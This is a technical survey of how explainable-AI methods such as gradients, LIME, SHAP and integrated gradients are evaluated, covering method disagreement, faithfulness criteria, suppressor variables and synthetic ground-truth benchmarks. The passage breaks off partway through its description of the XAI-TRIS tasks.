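# Benchmarks for evaluating explainable AI methods: design principles and known shortcomings

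## What explanation methods produce and what a benchmark of them contains

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to explain why a model gave a particular output. A deep neural network computes its output from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can find the reason for an output just by reading them. An explanation method takes a model, usually together with one of its outputs, and returns an account of why the model behaved that way. A doctor might want such an account of a model's flu diagnosis, or a loan applicant of a model's decision to reject the application. Dozens of these methods exist, and their explanations often contradict one another. An explainability benchmark is a fixed test that compares methods by giving them all the same task and scoring how well each one does.

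The commonest kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number for its importance to one output. A very small model is enough to show the idea. Let

score = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c

and let all three inputs equal 1, so that the score is 1. To say what a contributed, one must first decide what the absence of a would look like. Suppose an absent input counts as 0. This stand-in is the replacement value (many papers call it the baseline). Setting a to 0 costs the model 0.6 of its score, setting b to 0 costs 0.3 and setting c to 0 costs 0.1, so the attributions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they add up to the whole score.

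The replacement value matters even for a linear model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that when a linear model's inputs are independent, an input's attribution is its weight times its value minus its average, with the subtraction done first. If the average of a in the data is 0.9 and the other two averages are 0, then a gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and b becomes the most important input with 0.3, although the model and the input are unchanged.

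### The main families of methods

Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed this for every pixel of an image with a single backward pass. They motivated it with a linear model, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. In the three-input model, the gradients are the weights.

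A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which cover the whole straight line from the replacement values to the actual input. The method averages each feature's gradient along this line and multiplies the average by the change in that feature's value. The attributions then sum exactly to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends.

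Grad-CAM works on image networks built from convolutional layers, which turn a picture into a stack of coarse maps, each responding to some visual pattern. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and discards negative values. This produces a blurry heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the older networks the paper describes, and the method stretches it over the picture.

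Occlusion uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball.

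*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which makes many random variants of an input by removing some words or image patches and runs the model on all of them. LIME then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. In the paper's example, a patient's sneezing and headache count towards a flu diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

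SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the model's expected output, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. The number of input subsets doubles with each extra input, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs. With more inputs, users rely on approximations such as KernelSHAP, which estimates the values by regression on a sample of subsets, or on faster algorithms for particular model types, such as TreeSHAP for decision trees.

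Attribution is one of several forms of explanation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) defines a counterfactual as the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different prediction. For example, a loan would have been approved if the applicant's income had been slightly higher. Concept explanations use properties that people recognise, such as stripes, instead of single pixels. Verbal explanations are sentences written by the model itself or by another language model. Other work describes a network's internal parts, for instance by identifying a circuit, a subset of components said to carry out a given task. Evaluation research has concentrated on attribution, so most of the examples below do too.

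### The disagreement problem

On the three-input model, gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and occluding one input at a time all return 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their results differ when the model is nonlinear.

Two explanation methods can give different inputs the highest importance for the same model and output. For example, a model might have two inputs, p and q, and output the smaller of p and 1, plus 0.2q. If p = 2 and q = 1, the output is 1.2. The gradient method gives p an importance of 0, because the output stops rising with p once p reaches 1, and gives q an importance of 0.2. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from the replacement values, here both 0, to the actual inputs. The output rises with p for only the first half of that path, so the average gradient for p is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in p, which is 2, gives p an importance of 1.0, while q again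 gets 0.2.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the p part of this example to argue that plain gradients are defective, because they give p zero importance even though p plainly changed the output. This criticism is fair if the aim is to account for the whole output, but less fair if the user wants to know what a small change to p would do, which the gradient gives exactly. They call the choice between two results "somewhat subjective" in another case, where the output is the smaller of two inputs with values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with value 1, while a Shapley calculation splits it evenly.

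Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, gave the phenomenon its name and measured it. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all of them thought the raw importance values of different methods were not comparable at all. The simplest of the resulting measures is top-k agreement:

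agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

In the two-input case above, agreement is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2, so the choice of k can determine the result. This affects their own figures for COMPAS, one of their datasets, which describes criminal defendants with seven features. They compared top-five lists, and two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three, so agreement cannot fall below 0.6 however different the methods' rankings are.

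Measures that compare the order of features are harder to satisfy. Six methods make 15 pairs, and for a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of those pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Among the top 11 words in news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when applied to whole segments of a picture, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

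Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners what they do when explanation methods disagree. Of the 14 participants who had met the problem at work, 12 (86%) gave either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no answer. Seven of these 12 had personal habits, such as a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. The other two participants used a metric.

*XALIGN* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME still differ in the direction and size of the importance they give to the same range of a feature's values. *GRANITE* (2026) traces much of the conflict to how methods divide credit when features act jointly and how they handle correlated features. *XALIGN* also treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, but agreement seems to be weak evidence of correctness. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly throughout the COMPAS tests, as expected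 because SmoothGrad is an average of plain gradients, and they would share mistakes for the same reason. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), someone with two conflicting explanations cannot tell a meaningful difference from an artefact.

### Why there is no answer key

Ordinary accuracy benchmarks use labels to settle such disputes. The ImageNet data that Simonyan and colleagues used had 1.2 million training images sorted into 1,000 classes. Researchers test a classifier by comparing its predictions on new images with the labels people gave them. This works because the right answer is a fact about the image that a person can see.

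An explanation is correct if it matches how the model works. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME indicated that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. This is believable because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A human annotator asked to mark the decisive words would probably not have chosen "Posting". A benchmark based on that annotator's marks would therefore give a low score to a true account of the classifier and a high score to a false but sensible-looking one. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it is true to the model and plausible if it looks sensible to people.

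A benchmark's makers also cannot attach one correct explanation to each row of a dataset, because models that make the same predictions can use different features. Suppose that a and b always have the same value in the data. Then the models 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c and 0.9a + 0.1c give identical predictions on every row, but the second ignores b. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies the same explanation method to real models that agree in their predictions and still finds different attributions.

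Inspecting heat maps by eye does not help much in judging whether they are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their method also highlighted the leaf. The network may have used the leaf, or the method may have been wrong, and the heat map would look the same either way. They could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the model from faults in the explanation method, or either of these from side effects of altering the input, so they argued for their method from mathematical properties. Anyone who wants an empirical benchmark has to build a reference explanation, assume one, or find a way to evaluate methods without one.

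### The parts of a benchmark

A complete benchmark has six parts: the models to explain, the inputs to run them on, the explanation methods under test, a reference explanation (often called ground truth) or a substitute for it, a metric that turns each explanation into a score, and a rule for combining the scores. Many benchmarks include only some of these parts, and the user supplies the rest.

In the pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues adopted from earlier work, the inputs are photographs in which people have marked the objects. The test takes the highest point of a method's heat map and counts a hit if it falls on the object in question. The score is hits divided by hits plus misses. A deletion test, which has no reference, removes parts of the input in order of their claimed importance and records how fast the model's output falls. Sarpong and Commey describe it as an evaluation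 that can be applied to any attribution method. In a third example, a survey that Stefanowski reports, 148 people looked at animal photographs, each shown with up to six unnamed explanations, and picked at most two favourites.

| Part | Pointing game | Deletion test | Animal survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | User's choice | User's choice | An image network trained on familiar animals |
| Inputs | Photographs with marked objects | User's choice | Selected animal photographs |
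| Explanation methods | Any that gives a heat map | Any that ranks parts of the input | ACE, ProtoPNet and RISE |
| Reference or substitute | The marked object | The fall in the model's own output | Respondents' preferences |
| Metric | Hit or miss | Area under the output curve | Ranking points |
| Combining rule | Share of hits | User's choice | Sum of points |

The survey is the most complete of the three. ProtoPNet got 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643, but these totals don't show that ACE won on the bison and nearly tied on the elephant. Because respondents chose the explanations they liked, the points measure plausibility. The pointing game has a related weakness, because a network may recognise a boat partly by the water around it, and a method that correctly highlighted the water would be scored as a miss.

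### Tests on the machine and tests with people

Such tests are usually classified with a scheme from Doshi-Velez and Kim, which Stefanowski summarizes as three levels. At the first, experts carry out real tasks with the help of explanations. At the second, lay people carry out simpler tasks. At the third, no people take part and explanations are scored with a formula. The animal survey belongs to the second level. The deletion test and the pointing game belong to the third, even though the pointing game uses objects that people marked beforehand. Formula-based tests dominate the literature, mostly because they are cheap and repeatable.

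*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed only tests without human participants and found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations in 362 publications, which it sorted into 41 families. Half of the families have five references or fewer, and eight have only one. Twenty-five families apply to feature attributions, but only two have documented use on verbal explanations.

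Only two of the 41 families require a known answer in advance. One compares explanations with a dataset that includes reference explanations (119 references), and the other runs the methods on a model simple enough to read (12 references). Together they account for about 24% of the references in the review's table. That share overstates how often methods are checked against a known answer, because the dataset family includes human annotations as well as synthetic data, and an annotation records what a person thinks the model should have used. The other 39 families measure things like the size of an explanation, its stability under small changes to the input, or the drop in output after a deletion. Dembinsky and colleagues add that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. On a metric without one, a method that scores 0.7 may beat another that scores 0.6 even though both explain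 the model poorly.

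## Deciding what counts as a correct explanation

Benchmark designers have to decide what an explanation claims before they obtain a reference explanation. "Income was the most important input" could mean that a lending model's output depends heavily on income. It could also mean that income is related to whether people repay their loans, which is a claim about borrowers. A benchmark that asks customers to rate the sentence measures whether they find it convincing, which they may even if both claims are false.

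A benchmark therefore has to define whether a correct explanation should match what the model uses, what in the data is related to the outcome, or what people find convincing. The first two differ for the earlier model 0.9a + 0.1c. The model did not use b, but b was always equal to a, so it was just as strongly related to the outcome.

Faithfulness belongs to the first target and plausibility to the last. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) judge faithfulness only by the model's behaviour for a particular input, following a 2020 paper about language systems by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. This excludes readers' opinions, so a benchmark has to measure plausibility separately. High plausibility can even do harm when a clinician checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, because a convincing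 but unfaithful explanation will lead them to trust the model on the wrong grounds.

Jacovi and Goldberg later called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". Shanklin and colleagues report that Jacovi and Goldberg proposed to complete it by requiring an explanation to be faithful to the causal chain people attribute to it. On this view, people's reading of an explanation helps determine what it claims, but not whether it is right. Someone who sees the word "Posting" highlighted may conclude that the classifier would have answered differently without the word, or that the word alone was enough for the answer, and these two claims need different tests.

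### Suppressor variables

The model target and the data target conflict most sharply over suppressor variables, which are inputs unrelated to the outcome that still help a model by cancelling noise in another input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a minimal case. The outcome is a signal that is either 1 or −1, and the model receives two inputs:

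x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

model = x1 − x2

A model given only x2 can do no better than chance. A model given only x1 makes mistakes when the noise is large. For example, a signal of 1 with noise of −1.5 gives x1 = −0.5, which looks like the other class. Subtracting x2 from x1 removes the noise, so the model given both inputs is always right.

Suppose the signal is 1 and the noise is 0.5. Then x1 is 1.5, x2 is 0.5, and the output is 1. With replacement values of 0, the attributions are 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. The model uses x2, although x2 is unrelated to the outcome.

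Suppressors occur in ordinary data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Background lighting can play the same role in photographs.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how such a case misleads a reader. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Suppose the reading is 129. The formula predicts that reading for a healthy patient who ate 110 units, but after 10 units it predicts 89 for a healthy patient and 129 for a diabetic one. For a given reading, a bigger breakfast therefore makes diabetes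 less likely, and Shapley values show carbohydrates counting against the diagnosis. Someone who reads these values as a statement about health would conclude that a heavy breakfast protects against diabetes.

### Is it an error to credit a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues propose a condition called the statistical association property, which requires that any input a method gives non-zero importance be statistically associated with the outcome. The attributions 1.5 and −0.5 violate this condition.

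Their argument is based on how people use attributions, which they can misread by taking "important" to mean "related to the outcome". A doctor may reject a sound model because it relies on something irrelevant to the disease. An auditor who finds that a hiring model puts weight on sex may conclude that it discriminates, when the model might be using sex to remove irrelevant differences from another input. A scientist may look for a nonexistent link between x2 and the outcome, and a person who changes x2 in the real world will not change the outcome.

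They also make a stronger claim, which seems to me less convincing when applied to the attributions themselves.

In an equivalent example, they note that the model's output is statistically independent of x2 and infer that interventions on x2 would not affect the output. This inference holds only if x1 changes along with x2. If the noise rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the inputs become 1.6 and 0.6 and the output stays at 1. If a faulty sensor raises x2 alone to 0.6, the output falls to 0.9.

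The faulty sensor example is also the best objection to their argument. Anyone who wants to know how the model will behave when x2 is wrong or missing needs an explanation that credits x2, and leaving it out would make the explanation unfaithful. Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses. An attribution of −0.5 to x2 therefore describes the model correctly, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that x2 is related to the outcome.

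Users can draw the wrong conclusion even from a faithful attribution. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses models trained on watermarked images in which the watermark carried no information about the class. These models did equally well on images without the watermark, so "correcting" them for using it would have been unnecessary and might have made them less accurate.

The choice of target changes which methods a benchmark favours. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a version of the two-input problem with correlated noise, and found that gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all involve the suppressor. The Pattern method computes the covariance between each input and the model's output, and assigns the suppressor zero. In the example above, the covariance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Pattern succeeds because it uses the data as well as the model, but for the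 same reason it would not reveal the faulty sensor.

Deletion tests cannot settle whether x2 should count as important. Removing it makes the model less accurate, so a method would score higher for crediting it. Some benchmarks explicitly use the data target. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) count an input as important only if it is associated with the outcome, statistically or by construction, though they acknowledge that a model may use only some of those inputs.

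### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP users face the same choice in the software's settings. To work out the effect of knowing only some inputs, SHAP has to fill in the others. The interventional version fills them in independently of the known inputs, while the observational version uses values that tend to occur with the known inputs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the interventional version is true to the model, the observational version is true to the data, and the choice should depend on the application.

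Researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using records of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input. Interventional SHAP gave it no importance, while observational SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with the inputs. The observational result is false as a description of the model's formula, but it could help an auditor find out whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its makers left out.

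Two further experiments support the argument, though the second is more informative. In the first, Chen and colleagues ranked each loan applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. However, the model was linear in its log odds, so setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional SHAP value. The interventional ranking was therefore almost certain to do better. In the second experiment, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did from a sparse model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest.

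However, "true to the data" does not mean the same as the association property. Suppose the signal and the noise in the suppressor example are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. When the signal is 1 and the noise is −1, x1 = 0, x2 = −1 and the output is 1.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 1 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Interventional SHAP gives x1 no credit because x1 is at its average. Observational SHAP splits the credit because the signal can be determined only from both values together. Only Pattern gives the suppressor no credit. Either of the last two rows would be a defensible reference for a benchmark described as testing explanations "of the data".

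The association property also misses inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose two inputs are fair coin tosses and the outcome is 1 when they differ. Neither input alone is associated with the outcome, so a strict reading of the property forbids giving credit to either, although together they determine it. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at inputs one at a time is not enough. Their version of Shapley values measures what an input reveals about the outcome when the other inputs are set by intervention rather than merely observed. It gives the breakfast no importance for diabetes, but it needs a diagram of what causes what, which is available for synthetic data but often not for real data.

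SHAP users still disagree about whether to use the interventional or the observational version. Sarpong and Commey describe one group that recommends the interventional version for almost all uses, and another that prefers the observational version for risk management because the interventional version evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs.

### When either input is enough

Choosing the model target does not by itself determine which explanation is correct. For example, a model might output 1 if x1 or x2 is 1, and 0 otherwise. When both inputs are 1 and the replacement value is 0, an explanation might name x1 as the reason for the output.

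If x2 is set to 0 and x1 stays, the output is still 1, so x1 is sufficient. If x1 is set to 0 and x2 stays, the output is also 1, so x1 is not necessary. An explanation that names only x1 therefore passes a test of sufficiency but fails a test of necessity. An explanation that names both inputs passes both tests, but doesn't show that either input alone would have been enough.

If the model requires both inputs to be 1, the results are reversed:

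| Model, with both inputs at 1 | Output with only x1 kept | Fall in output when x1 is removed | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 or x2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same for both models. In the "or" model, the first input added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing, while the reverse is true in the "and" model. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets 0.5 in both models. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) gives another example, "(A and B) or (C and D)", in which no single condition is necessary or sufficient, though A and B together are sufficient.

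Even necessity can be measured in several ways. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures it by how often changing the input flips the output. In this case, changing x1 never flips the output of the "or" model, so the necessity of x1 is 0. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes a probabilistic measure, the share of cases with this output that also have this input value. If all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, the output is 1 in three of them and x1 is 1 in two of those three, so the necessity of x1 is 2/3. Unlike the flip measure, which concerns this one case, this share describes the model's behaviour across many cases.

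### What the impossibility theorems add

The identical Shapley values are one example of a general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that satisfy two popular axioms. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the total change in output, as described earlier for integrated gradients. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both axioms.

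"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" proves that complete and linear feature attribution methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It covers common tasks such as describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features and telling people what to change to get a different decision.

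With the "or" and "and" models, for example, someone who knows only that the attributions are 0.5 and 0.5 cannot tell whether removing x1 would change the output. Running the model once with x1 set to 0 answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once a real task is made concrete, simply evaluating the model many times can outperform complex attribution methods.

The theorems show that these methods can fail, but not how often they fail on the networks people train in practice. A benchmark can measure that rate if it states the task. The theorems also show that satisfying the axioms is no substitute for this measurement, because a method may satisfy both and still be useless for the task.

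### What faithfulness leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests disagree because requiring an explanation to match the model leaves three choices open: what the explanation claims, which altered inputs to compare with the original, and how to combine the comparisons into one score. They rewrote eight published metrics in terms of these three choices and found that the metrics differ in exactly those respects.

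In one of their constructed examples of this disagreement, a model has four inputs and a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. Three explanations each rank a different pair of inputs highest. The table shows their infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with sufficiency given as the score that remains.

| Top two inputs | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Score with only these two kept (higher is better) | Score lost when these two are removed (higher is better) |
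|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The numbers contain no measurement error, so more careful measurement would not remove the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the open choices must depend on the explanation's intended use.

The paper finds that the eight metrics share one idea of accuracy, but this is partly because its framework admits only metrics that compare the model's scores on different inputs, and excludes tests that retrain the model. The paper also mentions the rival idea that an explanation is faithful only if it is an intermediate step in the model's internal computation. None of the eight metrics tests for this.

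### A worked case: credit-denial notices

US law requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A correct explanation must therefore describe what the model uses. Otherwise, a lender could give a harmless-sounding reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. The rules do not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons.

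Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure groups related inputs into factors such as credit history and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

The reference profile serves as the replacement value, and here the purpose of the explanation narrows the choice of profile. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. Both purposes favour a profile close to the approval threshold. One of the regulator's example methods likewise compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure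 with a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of every input.

Knowing how an explanation will be used does not settle how it should treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default (the scale on which the model adds up risk), but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the high credit use was a reporting error, correcting it alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

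Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so both factors get zero, as in the "or" model, and the notice may omit the penalty.

Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases. They say that anyone who defends the Shapley ranking must explain why a factor's share of the joint effect should decide what the applicant is told. They leave how to judge and combine the model's responses to future work. The case narrows only one of the three open choices and does not settle it. Designers of a benchmark for such notices could justify a reference profile near the threshold, but they would have to report how the ranking of methods changes with the treatment of joint effects.

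### Definitions before methods

Most research papers do not make these choices explicit. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to give a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. At least about four-fifths of the papers that claimed to test faithfulness therefore did not claim to give a formal definition. These figures are rough, since the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

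They also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners. Nine used only models simple enough to read, so the main results cover the other 34, most of them academics. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution. Respondents could choose several goals, and 20 wanted to understand patterns in data while 18 wanted to debug or improve a model, so people use the same family of methods for both the data and model targets. To check correctness, 15 compared explanations with expert knowledge, which risks rewarding plausibility rather than correctness, and 12 used a quantitative metric. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

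Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers to define the problem before proposing a method. The definition must specify what is being explained and to whom, though it need not be purely mathematical. They cite counterfactuals as a good example, because "the smallest change that alters the prediction" is a goal that others can test. They acknowledge that deep learning produced working methods before theory, but argue that it had measurable gains in accuracy to show which methods worked, while explainability research has no comparably clear signal of progress.

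## Planting the decisive features in the data

Once a benchmark's makers have decided what a correct explanation should match, they need a reference explanation for each input. They can get one by generating the data themselves, putting all the information about the label in one known part of the input and filling the rest with material unrelated to the label. A model that predicts the label well should then rely on the planted part, and a good explanation should point to it.

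Suppose the task is to tell pictures of a T from pictures of an L. The benchmark's designers write a program that draws one of the two shapes on a noisy background and records which pixels the shape covers. This record, called the mask, is the reference explanation. They generate thousands of pictures, train a network on most of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. They run each explanation method on the test pictures, usually only those that the network classified correctly, and compare the resulting heat maps with the masks. Finally, they score a few maps made without the network, such as maps of random numbers, to learn what score a worthless explanation would get.

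### Comparing a heat map with a mask

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, defined the two usual scores:

mass score = attribution inside the mask / total attribution

top-k score = (number of the k highest pixels that lie inside the mask) / k

Here k is the number of pixels in the mask. If an image has four pixels with attributions 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the mask marks pixels 1 and 2, the mass score is (0.5 + 0.1) / 1 = 0.6. The two pixels with the highest attributions are 1 and 3, and only pixel 1 is in the mask, so the top-2 score is 0.5.

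An uninformative map that gives all four pixels the same value gets a mass score of 0.5, because the mask covers half the picture, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better. Scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless each is reported with the score of an uninformative map.

The mass score penalizes a correct explanation less than the top-2 score does when the model needs only part of the planted feature. If the network uses only pixel 1, the correct attributions are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mass score is then 1, while the top-2 score is 1 or 0.5, depending on which of the tied pixels is ranked second.

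Both scores need one non-negative number per pixel, but most methods return three signed numbers for a colour pixel. If red gets 0.5, green −0.4 and blue −0.1, adding them gives 0 and adding their absolute values gives 1. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and reported the highest-scoring one for each method and score. They chose the methods' other settings in the same way, on the benchmark itself, so their results are best cases. They acknowledge that someone who applies a method to a new problem has no mask to tune it on.

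### Pasted objects, mosaics and altered photographs

Several benchmarks start from ordinary photographs. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen image benchmarks with planted references, including BAM (Yang and Kim, 2019). BAM pastes objects from one photo collection onto scenes from another, such as a dog onto a bedroom. Each picture is labelled with both its object and its scene, so one network can learn to name the object and another to name the scene.

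The dog should matter more to the object network than to the scene network, so BAM's main score is the share of attribution in the dog's region for the object network minus the share for the scene network. If a method gives the region 0.6 of its attribution for the first network and 0.2 for the second, it scores 0.4. An edge detector produces the same map for both networks, so it scores 0. A second score uses only the scene network and measures whether the region gets less attribution when the dog covers it. These comparisons don't require specifying exactly how important the dog is to either network, but they penalize a method only lightly if it puts most of its attribution in the wrong place both times.

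Mosaics need no new training. Arias-Duart and colleagues put photographs of different classes side by side, typically in a two-by-two grid, and use an explanation method to explain the network's score for one class. Their metric, Focus, is the share of attribution that falls on the tiles showing that class. If one of the four tiles matches, a map that spreads attribution evenly gets 0.25.

Because the network processes all the tiles at once, a tile with a dog may lower its score for "cat", and a faithful method should then give the dog tile a negative attribution. Fresz and colleagues extended Focus to count positive and negative attributions separately. Rao and colleagues modified the networks so that the tiles of one class cannot influence the score of another. This makes the reference reliable, but the methods then explain a modified network. A network trained on single photographs may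 also behave unusually on a mosaic, whichever metric is used.

Zhou and colleagues planted features by altering photographs with blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. They set up the data so that a classifier can reach high accuracy only by relying on the alteration. In a simple version, the designers randomly give each picture one of two labels and add a watermark to every picture with the first label. A network that ignores the watermark will be right half the time on new pictures, so one that is right 95% of the time must be using it. An explanation's score is the share of its attribution that falls on the altered region. A watermark covers a small region, but a blur can affect most of the picture, in which case even a random attribution map will score well.

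### Rendered scenes with questions

In a photograph of a single object, a method can score well by highlighting whatever stands out. Arras and colleagues designed CLEVR-XAI so that the important object can change while the picture stays the same. The benchmark gives a network a computer-rendered scene of 3 to 10 simple solids on a plain grey surface, along with a question such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Only the sphere matters for that question, but the same scene can be used with a question about a cube, which makes the cube the important object.

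The network is trained on an existing set of 70,000 scenes and about 700,000 questions. The benchmark has 10,000 new scenes with 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex ones. Because the benchmark removes nothing from the scenes at test time, it avoids the out-of-distribution inputs that a deletion test may create.

For the simple questions, the mask covers the object the question asks about. A looser mask covers all the objects and provides a basic check, since no method should highlight the grey surface. The complex questions have no single correct mask. For example, if a question asks about objects of the same size as a small, shiny, brown sphere, the narrowest mask contains only the sphere. A wider one adds the other small objects. The widest question-specific mask also includes a large purple cylinder, because the program behind the question selects all the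 shiny objects before narrowing them down to the sphere. Arras and colleagues accept that these masks rest on different assumptions, and the steps the network takes need not match any of them.

In an announcement from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, Samek said of the network that "we know exactly what the model has to look at". This is a claim about the task, and the network might solve it another way. He also said he was pleased that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which he helped invent, was among the best methods. LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. This result from LRP's own developers would be more convincing if the methods had not been tuned on the benchmark, although the competing methods were tuned on it too.

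### Tetrominoes in noise

XAI-TRIS, the benchmark by Clark and colleagues that uses the data target, was designed to include suppressor variables. Its pictures are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** the program adds a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes are in the same places, but they scale the background's values.
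- **Moved and rotated:** the program places a T or an L at a random position and turns it by a random multiple of 90 degrees.
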